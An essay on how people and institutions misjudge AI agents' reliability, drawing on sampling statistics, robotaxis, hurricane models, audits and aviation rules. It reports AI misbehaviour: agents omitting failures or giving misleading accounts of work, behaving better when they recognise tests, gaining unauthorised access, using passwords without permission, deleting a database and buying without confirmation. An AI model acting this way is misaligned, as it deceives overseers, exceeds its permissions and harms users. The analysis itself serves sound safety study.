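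Even a person who notices every failure may not see any for a long time if they are rare. Suppose a system has never failed in n tasks. If its failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a record is:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If a system completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. This is the highest failure rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n tasks. So 300 tasks without a failure support a claim of 99% reliability, and a claim of 99.9% needs about 3,000.

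People are usually satisfied with much less evidence. After 20 clean runs, an agent could still fail on up to 14% of tasks. After 50 uneventful robotaxi rides, a passenger can conclude, at this level of confidence, only that the car crashes no more than about once in 17 rides. Waymo's rate is closer to one crash in 156,000 rides, so a passenger's own experience gives them almost no way to distinguish a very safe car from a fairly dangerous one.

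Formal tests can have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which is enough to compare agents across many tasks. But an agent that succeeds all five times on a single task could still have a failure rate of up to 45% on it.

Showing that the worst failures are rare enough takes an enormous amount of use. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years. Slotkin's figures for Waymo cover roughly 220 million miles, which would not quite be enough even without a single death. In aviation, Rabanser and colleagues note that the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight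 hours. By the rule of three, an aircraft would need three billion flight hours without such an error to show from its record alone that it met the target.

These calculations assume that people notice every failure. If they notice only a share d of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 3/(d × n). With a detection rate of 10%, 3,000 apparently clean runs support only 99% reliability, the same as 300 clean runs that were checked thoroughly. A developer with limited time might therefore learn more by thoroughly checking a random tenth of an agent's work than by glancing at all of it.

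### Learning from small samples

People also tend to treat an event they have rarely or never seen as less likely than it is. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004) asked people to choose between gambles. Some read the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and others drew sample outcomes from each gamble for as long as they liked. Those who drew samples chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were, while those who read the probabilities chose as if rare outcomes were more likely.

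Small samples explain part of this difference. Someone who draws ten times from a gamble with a 5% chance of a loss has a 60% chance of never seeing one. The people who drew samples also gave more weight to their most recent draws, which makes a rare event matter even less if it came early.

Underweighting rare events is consistent with the finding that people react more strongly to failures than to successes. People can overreact to the failures they see and still have too much trust on average, because most of them haven't seen one. Suppose 1,000 developers each give an agent 100 tasks, the agent fails on 0.5% of tasks, and each developer notices every failure in their own tasks. About 61% of the developers will see no failures and may conclude that the agent never fails. A developer who sees one, with k at 5, will trust the agent about 95%, which is too little. Almost nobody will arrive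 at the correct figure of 99.5%.

Robotaxis may produce a similar split between riders, who have mostly seen safe rides, and everyone else, who mostly hears about crashes. The crash data suggest that Waymo riders have the more accurate view, but they could hardly have gathered enough evidence for it from their own rides.

### What people stop learning when they stop using a system

Gao and Lee's simulated operators stopped learning about some machines once they stopped using them. Denrell and March (2001) had already described the general problem in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one or a cold one.

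Denrell and March argue that early bad luck has a more lasting effect than early good luck, because people who are lucky at first keep using the system and later failures correct their opinion, while people who are unlucky leave before anything can correct theirs. Suppose new users abandon a 90% reliable agent if either of their first two tasks fails. About 19% of them will leave, having seen it succeed at most half the time. If the other 81% go on to learn its true reliability, the average estimate across everyone will be about 82% at most, so users as a group will undertrust the agent even though nobody misread the evidence they had.

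People who keep using an agent would learn from its later failures if they saw them, but when detection is low, they don't. This is a reason to expect lasting overtrust of systems whose failures are hidden. When failures are obvious, the hot stove effect is a reason to expect lasting undertrust instead.

Undertrust of this kind is probably easier to fix than overtrust, because people who have given up on an agent can try it again on a task where a mistake would be harmless and easy to see, while those who trust it too much have had no bad experience that would lead them to question their trust.

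### AI agents that keep changing

An accurate record of an AI agent's reliability can quickly go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A developer who gave the first model 50 tasks every working day would have run about 2,000 before the second came out, fewer than the 3,000 runs without a failure needed to support 99.9% reliability. The old record is still some evidence about the new model, because the two versions are probably similar, but it can't show faults that the update introduced.

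Professional reviews can also go out of date when a product changes. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops, confusing responses and a tendency to stop before the task was complete. OpenAI believed that some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. The company has an interest in saying so, but readers can't easily check whether the complaints apply to the version now on sale.

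An agent can also become less reliable when nobody has changed the model, because it depends on databases, websites and other software that can change. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time to catch declines in reliability that might otherwise go unnoticed.

### When the agent reports on its own work

The advisers in the experiments gave a single answer, but an agent may work for an hour and then summarise what it did. Many users will read only the summary, so how often they notice failures depends heavily on whether the summary includes them.

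OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

If an agent reports half as many of its failures, its user can miss three times as many. Suppose an agent reports 80% of its failures and the user finds half of the rest. The user then misses 10% of all failures. If the agent reports only 40%, the user misses 30%, even though the agent fails no more often and the user is just as careful.

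A summary can also be wrong in a way that reassures the reader. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. An automated grader had marked some of the model's solutions as cheating, but after skimming them and reading the model's account, peralice thought the grader was wrong. On looking more closely, peralice found that the numbers in the model's account differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. This is one anecdote from a forum post, but peralice was looking for cheating and had a grader's warning, which is much more help than an ordinary user gets.

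### When a model recognises a test

People who can't see enough failures in their own work can look at test results instead. Those results are a good guide only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and models may be able to tell the two apart. The UK AI Security Institute raised this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

In one of peralice's test environments, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, Fable 5.2 could look much more honest in tests it recognises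 than it is in ordinary use.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved its success rate in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen think some models did badly because they guessed the purpose wrong.

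Tests can make a model look better or worse than it is in real use, so people can't correct for the error just by trusting the results a little less. They need to know how the particular model behaves outside the test. OpenAI has begun to track the gap by comparing its tests with records of real use, but individual users don't have those records.

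## Whether institutions judge AI more accurately than individuals

Companies, regulators and insurers can collect records that no individual user has. In the earlier example, most of the 1,000 developers who each gave an agent 100 tasks saw no failures. An employer who pooled all 100,000 tasks would see about 500 failures and could estimate that the failure rate is between 0.46% and 0.54%. Institutions can also pay for tests and wait for the results before deciding.

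However, a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, and thorough checking is expensive. Institutions also get much of their evidence about an AI system from the company that sells it. Their advantages over individuals seem to matter most when outcomes arrive quickly and outsiders can see them.

### Scoring hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center is probably the best example of an institution whose trust in AI tracks how reliable the AI is. Its forecasters assessed an experimental Google DeepMind model in real time during the 2025 season, according to WPLG Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025). In 2026 the center added the model to some of the forecast blends it uses as guidance. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, now counts the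 model among the best aids for predicting a storm's path and strength. He also singled out HCCA, the center's own blend, which gives more weight to the models that have performed best and corrects for their biases.

Within days of a forecast, everyone knows where the storm went. Forecasters measure the error in its position in nautical miles and the error in its wind speed in knots. They can then compare a model with a simple baseline drawn from the behaviour of past storms:

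skill = 1 − (model's average error / baseline's average error)

If the baseline is off by 200 miles on average and a model by 80, the model's skill is 60%. A model that does worse than the baseline has negative skill.

James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled the forecast errors for 2026 up to 6 September. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than any other publicly available model, and up to 30% better than the center's official forecast at five days, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). On storm strength, it only did about as well as the official forecast, and HCCA was the most accurate. A European AI model had shown promise in predicting paths, but its strength forecasts had negative skill. Its developers have since introduced a correction that cut the error by a factor of three in a test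 on the 2025 storms. Such scores let forecasters trust a model's predictions of a storm's path without trusting its predictions of strength.

The detection rate for bad forecasts is also close to 100%. Forecasters can score a model even if they ignored its forecast, so a model that falls out of favour can regain their trust. The center updates its forecasts every six hours, so a week-long storm produces 28 of them. These provide less evidence than 28 independent tests because forecasts for the same storm tend to share errors.

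Forecasters don't need to understand the model to trust it. The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy said he did not know why it gets the right answer, and that this made forecasters a little uncomfortable (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). In Lee and See's terms, their trust is based on performance rather than process.

The model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths are more accurate than the official ones, which could mean that the center trusts it too little. But the center also has a reason not to follow a single model, because a blend can be more accurate than its best member. If two models are typically off by 60 and 90 miles, and their errors are independent and unbiased, the most accurate blend gives them weights of about 69% and 31% and is typically off by about 50 miles. Blending helps less when models make the same mistakes, as real ones often do. DeepMind's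 model has predicted paths better than HCCA, which is a blend, at four and five days.

The center also gives up some accuracy on purpose, because officials planning an evacuation need forecasts that don't swing back and forth. For Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped around, and Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right path sooner. So the 30% gap doesn't measure undertrust. Whether the center should rely more on the model depends on whether the extra accuracy outweighs the harm from less consistent warnings.

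### Crash reports without mileage

US regulators keep much worse records on self-driving cars. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, mainly so that it can track defects and enforce recalls. It does not require them to report mileage, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

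Even counting the crashes took a lot of work. The IIHS researchers removed hundreds of redundant records, along with cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. That left 736 crashes. They used details in each report to decide which of these a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted a crash as reportable if an airbag had deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and left the scene.

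Only 22% of the crashes passed this test. Waymo's cars were in 89 of them, Cruise's in 50, Zoox's in 10 and other companies' in 10. We can't tell from these totals which company's cars were safest, because we also need to know how far they drove. If Cruise's cars had driven 5 million miles, they would have had 10 crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate in the study. If they had driven 25 million, they would have had two, about half the human rate. A regulator who knows the number of crashes but not the mileage has much the same problem as a newspaper reader who hears about crashes but not safe rides.

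IIHS published its results for crashes between 2021 and 2024 in July 2026. Its president, David Harkey, said the data system was not good enough for continuous monitoring as the industry expands. A 2025 rule change brought the threshold for reporting a crash closer to the one for human drivers, which should make future comparisons between the two easier. But it will also be harder to tell whether a company's cars have improved, because the older figures include minor scrapes that the newer ones leave out.

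This seems to be a flaw in how the institutions are designed rather than a limit on what they can know, since the companies surely know their own mileage and a regulator could require them to report it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

There is no record of catastrophes from which to calculate the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued in August that the risk from its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

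An example with invented numbers shows why the reason matters. Suppose the chance that a model is seriously misaligned is between 1% and 30%, and a misaligned model would have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then at most 0.03%. If greater capability raised a misaligned model's chance of causing a catastrophe to 10%, the overall risk would be between 0.1% and 3%, even if nobody had learned anything new about misalignment. An institution can therefore be right that today's risk is low and still have little idea whether the system is trustworthy.

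Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, but outsiders could not check much of the underlying evidence.

METR had far more access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, so readers know evidence is missing but can't judge it themselves.

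More access did not settle every disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had updated it since its previous risk report.

Competition gives a company reasons to judge its own risks leniently. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin objected that Anthropic's revised safety policy no longer commits it to slow down on its own if it can't show that risks are low. Amodei said the change gave the company necessary flexibility, and argued that a company at the frontier has more influence on the industry's standards.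 He may be right, but a company that believes this has a moral reason to keep going as well as a commercial one. Amodei also listed decisions in which Anthropic had accepted commercial costs for safety, so competition evidently doesn't determine everything the company does.

### Getting used to a known flaw

Institutions can also misjudge a risk after years of careful record-keeping. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, meant to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. Engineers found damage to the seals after several flights, although the design allowed for none. Each time, the shuttle returned safely, and NASA and its contractor judged the damage an acceptable risk. In January 1986, a seal failed on an unusually cold morning and *Challenger* broke apart, killing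 all seven people on board.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People in an institution notice a departure from its own standards, nothing bad happens, and they come to treat the departure as normal. The next, slightly larger departure then looks small. In her account, the people involved mostly followed the rules and thought they were being careful.

NASA's engineers kept inspecting the seals and writing down what they found, unlike people with automation complacency, who stop checking. The engineers saw the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so a high detection rate would not have been enough.

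Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. The 24 earlier flights could not have supported the managers' figure. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, they showed only that the risk was probably below about 12%, and none had launched in such cold weather. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so even the engineers were slightly optimistic.

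The same thing could happen with AI agents. Suppose a company's agent occasionally uses a password without permission. Staff investigate the first case and find no harm. By the twentieth, they call the behavior a known quirk and stop investigating. But 20 harmless cases on test servers are weak evidence about what will happen when the agent finds the password to a customer database.

Anthropic claims in its report that experience with its earlier models makes severe, undiscovered misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. That experience is reasonable evidence if the company would have noticed such misalignment in the earlier models. However, Anthropic acknowledges that models may be better at covert behaviour, and more often aware of being tested, than it believes. If so, its good record may partly reflect a failure to detect problems. Anthropic also bases its assessment on the models' training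 and on tests of their behaviour.

### The strike on a school in Minab

A military can keep outsiders from judging how well it used its data, even when it has more data than any company. On 28 February 2026, the US and Israel went to war with Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in November, reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

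Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web quoted Amodei in June as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

These replies don't rule out overtrust. Software can work as designed while people rely on it for something it can't do, such as noticing that a building has become a school. A person can also make the final decision without checking much, as happens with permission prompts for coding agents. The rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't by itself show that review was rushed, because 50 teams working in parallel would have had over an hour for each target.

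The press reports don't prove overtrust either. If the intelligence was out of date, careful officers without AI might have made the same mistake. To settle the question, investigators would need to know what the system recommended, what the reviewers saw, how long they took and how often they had rejected earlier recommendations. The Pentagon is most likely to have those records, but its own judgment is in doubt.

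### How insurers treat AI agents

Insurers have a stronger financial reason to judge reliability accurately. If they overestimate it, they pay out more than they collect, and if they underestimate it, a cheaper competitor can take their customers. A basic premium is the chance of a loss multiplied by its average size, plus an allowance for costs and uncertainty. An insurer with few past claims has little basis for estimating the chance or size of a loss.

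Many insurers want the option not to cover AI at all. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

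An insurer may exclude losses caused by AI agents even if it thinks agents rarely fail, because it is more worried about many customers having the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 because of an agent's mistake. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the mistakes are independent, claims will nearly always fall between $7 million and $13 million. Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update causes the loss at all of them. Expected claims are still $10 million, but in one year out of 100 the insurer owes $1 billion.

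An executive at the insurance broker Aon made a similar point to the Financial Times, saying that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one AI provider's mistake. An individual company has no reason to share this worry, so it could sensibly rely on an agent that its insurer refuses to cover.

Some insurers sell cover for AI, and they often test the system first. Armilla, whose policies are backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched cover in 2025 for AI that performs worse than expected. A policy might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Even a fairly unreliable chatbot could be covered this way, as long as someone had measured how reliable it was. A premium based on tests could help customers judge reliability, though it would reflect the likely cost of a failure as well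 as the chance of one.

### What outside auditors could find

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the voluntary commitments signed in September by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. In December, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. They face no penalties for missing the date, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

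Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the deadline for agreeing on control standards comes later, in January. So the companies are supposed to choose their auditors before they settle the standards the auditors might check them against.

An auditor with access to a company's logs could check reliability by drawing a random sample of real sessions, counting the failures and comparing the failure rate with the one in the company's tests. It could also estimate how many failures the company misses. Suppose the company has found 40 serious incidents in a set of sessions. An auditor searches the same sessions independently and finds 30, of which 20 were already on the company's list. The company had caught two-thirds of the incidents the auditor found, which suggests that its 40 incidents are about two-thirds of the total, or about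 60 in all. If only five of the auditor's 30 had been on the list, the company's estimated detection rate would be about 17% and the estimated total 240.

This method works only if the two searches are independent and all incidents are equally easy to find. If the company and the auditor use the same AI model to read the logs, they will probably miss the same incidents, and the estimate will be too low. Sampling also can't show that catastrophic failures are rare enough, because that would require an enormous number of sessions. And a company's logs may not record what happened after a customer acted on a wrong answer.

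Preparing for outside review can uncover failures. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed others in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

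Who chooses and pays the auditor may matter as much as access. The best evidence comes from an experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013). When factories hired their own auditors, as was usual, the auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution. Independent checks found that 59% did. For other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more accurately, and the plants polluted less.

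AI auditors may guard their reputations more carefully than the pollution auditors in Gujarat did, and they will face much more public attention. But under the accord each company hires its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, and an AI company's safety is much harder to recheck than a smokestack reading.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to audit yet because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify. She argues that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. Confidential audits could still catch problems, but the public would have to take the auditors' word for how serious those problems were.

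## What mismatched trust implies for the pace of deployment

The pace of deployment is the rate at which an AI system gets more tasks, less checking and higher stakes. In many workplaces nobody plans this pace. People hand over a little more each time the system seems to work, so if they misjudge its reliability, they expand its use too quickly or too slowly.

Suppose a team gives a coding agent access to live customer data after it completes 20 tasks without a visible failure. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks will pass this test 82% of the time. One that fails on 5% will pass 36% of the time, or 60% if the team notices only half of its failures, so the team will give access to many agents that should not have it.

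Real users seem to loosen controls in a similar way. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. The share was rising by about one percentage point a week. The agent may have been improving too, but individual users had little way to measure by how much.

Too little trust delays the deployment of systems that are already safer than the alternative. Too much trust can also lead to too little later, as when the Three Mile Island accident led regulators to tighten the rules for well-run nuclear plants too.

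### The case against waiting

The best-known argument for moving quickly is *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND. It compares letting consumers use self-driving cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting did not save lives under any of the conditions Kalra and Groves explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

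RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios:

| | Sell cars when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The strict policy delays nearly perfect cars by only five years. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the late start, since people take decades to replace their cars.

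The argument assumes that self-driving cars need to drive a lot to become much safer. Kalra and Groves thought rapid improvement was implausible without widespread use. Waymo's record is some evidence against this. Its cars crashed much less than human drivers over their first 50 million or so driverless miles, a distance Americans drive in under ten minutes. But this took Waymo more than a decade of development, so its progress was not obviously rapid.

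It is also hard to tell when a self-driving car has become 10% safer than human drivers. Kalra told RAND that there was no accepted way to measure this. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a standard calculation suggests that self-driving cars would need to drive roughly 24 billion miles to show a 10% improvement from deaths alone. Police-reportable crashes are far more common, so about 60 million miles would be enough to show the same improvement in those. A regulator could therefore apply the 10% rule only by assuming that fewer ordinary crashes mean fewer deaths.

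RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the research.

### What a backlash would do to the numbers

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model whose inputs include how fast people adopt automated vehicles and how fast those vehicles improve. Public reaction to crashes is not a separate input, although a user could represent it as slower adoption.

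Self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than people would still cause many deaths for the public to react to. Suppose they drive 100 billion miles a year, about 3% of the US total. Human drivers would cause about 1,000 deaths over that distance, and cars that are 10% safer would cause about 900. Reporters could cover all of those deaths, but nobody could identify the 100 people the cars saved.

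Kalra acknowledged that a major backlash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. The RAND scenarios can show how likely a backlash would have to be to change the result. If q is the chance of a backlash and b is the number of lives the cars still save when one happens, then:

expected lives saved by early sale = (1 − q) × 1.1 million + q × b

Waiting saves 580,000 lives, if it carries no risk of a backlash. It becomes the better policy when q is above these values:

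| Lives saved despite a backlash | Chance of backlash at which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47% |
| 300,000 | 65% |
| 500,000 | 87% |

Early sale is therefore still better than late sale even with a fairly large risk of backlash, but a middle policy could be better than both. Suppose the middle policy is to wait until the cars are 50% safer, which would save 950,000 lives without a backlash, and that a backlash would wipe out all the benefit of either policy. If the chance of a backlash is 40% with early sale and 10% with the middle policy, early sale saves an expected 660,000 lives and the middle policy saves 855,000. These numbers are invented, but Kalra also thought the right answer was probably somewhere in between.

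Nobody has a good estimate of the chance of a backlash. Cruise lost its permits and later its funding after its 2023 crash, while Waymo kept expanding, so a failure at one company doesn't necessarily stop its competitors. But one operator's failure can lead to restrictions on others, as when Germany decided to close reactors after Fukushima.

### How regulators let twin-engine jets fly further from airports

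Regulators can also tie each increase in autonomy or risk to measured reliability. Aviation regulators have done this for decades with the extended operations (ETOPS) rules, which govern flights far from any airport where they could land.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traditionally kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 the agency allowed 207 minutes for some North Pacific flights, and the 2007 rule allowed still longer routes.

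The main measure is how often engines shut down in flight. The FAA divides the number of shutdowns over the past 12 months by the hours the engines ran, counting every plane in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine. The FAA's *Appendix K* sets the thresholds in the first two columns below. The third column is a rough estimate of the chance that the remaining engine also fails before the plane can land, assuming that engines fail independently and at a constant rate:

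| Time from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing the second engine |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 or fewer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 or fewer | 1 in 17,000 |
| Beyond 180 minutes (240 in this example) | 0.01 or fewer | 1 in 25,000 |

Planes could fly farther from an airport while the risk from each shutdown fell. Manufacturers that qualify for 120 minutes with a shutdown rate above 0.02 must also list changes that would lower it to 0.02.

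The manufacturer normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before it can apply. The expected number of shutdowns in that time is 12 or 13 at a rate of 0.05, and five at a rate of 0.02. That is usually enough to tell a poor engine from a good one, but not to distinguish a rate of 0.02 from 0.01 with much confidence. The FAA therefore examines the cause of each shutdown as well as the count. Airlines also need their own experience, normally a year at 120 minutes before they can fly at 180.

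Two-engine extended flights still grew under the gates, from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Before the programme, the FAA thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve, but rates later fell to 0.01 or lower. The FAA gives much of the credit to the design and maintenance work that its rules required. The agency is assessing its own programme, and engines would probably have improved somewhat anyway, but airlines had a strong incentive to fix faults because longer routes depended on it.

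ETOPS is also a partial answer to Kalra and Groves' objection to waiting. Engines built up most of their early service record on ordinary routes, where a pilot could land soon after a shutdown, so the rules limited where experience came from without preventing it. Cars are harder to restrict in this way, because even a slow one on a quiet street can kill a pedestrian.

### What carries over to AI agents

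The most useful lesson from ETOPS is to measure a fairly common warning sign instead of the disaster. At a rate of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, a twin-engine plane has one engine shutdown in about 6,200 eight-hour flights, according to Defense Daily. Even at a rate of 0.02 and three hours from an airport, both engines would fail independently on only about one eight-hour flight in 52 million, or once every 140 years with 1,000 flights a day. A regulator who waited for double failures would learn almost nothing. For AI agents, a company could count attempts to delete protected data or use a password without permission, including attempts that a safeguard blocks.

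The FAA can also shorten an airline's permitted distance or withdraw its approval if a series of shutdowns has a common cause. It does not act on the shutdown rate alone, because the rate for a small fleet is noisy. An airline with ten planes that each fly ten hours a day would exceed 0.01 for a year after a single shutdown. A business with only a few agents would have the same problem, and would do better to pool its records with those of other businesses.

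AI companies can gather experience much faster than airlines. If 10,000 copies of an agent run at once, they accumulate 250,000 hours of experience in 25 hours. But three features of agents make those hours less useful.

The FAA approves a particular combination of airframe and engine. The equivalent for an agent would be a model together with its software, instructions and tools, and companies may change any of these within weeks. The FAA also has a way to approve new designs early, which it introduced with the Boeing 777. A manufacturer must show that it has removed the faults of its earlier planes, and must pass demanding ground and flight tests. A mixed route requires 15,000 engine-hours of service and most of the same tests. A new version of an agent could inherit part of the old version's record on similar terms, but engineers understand how a new engine differs from an old one much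 better than they understand how a new version of an agent differs from the last.

Agents also do more varied work than aircraft engines, which do much the same job over an ocean as over land. An agent that rarely fails at building web pages may often fail at moving a database. Each kind of task would therefore need its own failure rate, estimated from fewer runs.

Correlated failures may be the most serious difference. ETOPS limits maintenance on both engines during the same visit, because one mechanic's mistake could disable both. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake on one task in 1,000 and a second agent checks its work. If the checker misses a random tenth of these mistakes, one in 10,000 tasks goes wrong. If both agents use the same model and the checker misses 80% of them, eight in 10,000 go wrong. A company that assumed the two agents' errors were independent would underestimate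 the risk by a factor of eight.

OpenAI has adopted aviation's approach as a goal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It concedes that matching the rigor of such documents in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new levels of capability bring new kinds of complexity.

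### Whether high-stakes fields adopt AI slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of Rabanser's co-authors on the study of agent reliability, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that high-stakes fields will adopt AI slowly, over decades. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A system can be highly capable and still fail too often to trust with serious work.
2. Test results don't settle how often it will fail in real use.
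3. Where failures are costly, organisations and regulators therefore want evidence from real use, which takes time to collect.

Rabanser and colleagues give three examples of agents that seemed capable in internal assessments and then failed in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

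The contrast between coding agents and robotaxis supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is adopted slowly in high-stakes work. Coding agents have spread rapidly, and Anthropic reports that teams at Adobe, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health already let Claude Code run with an automated check instead of human approval. But most coding is not high-stakes in their sense, because programmers can test code before they use it and undo many mistakes. Robotaxis, where a mistake can kill, took much longer to arrive.

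However, programmers also write software for hospitals, banks and power stations, so an agent can enter a high-stakes field as an ordinary office tool without going through any approval process for that field. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving more types of action without close review than other respondents did. The US military also used an AI-enabled system to help select targets in Iran.

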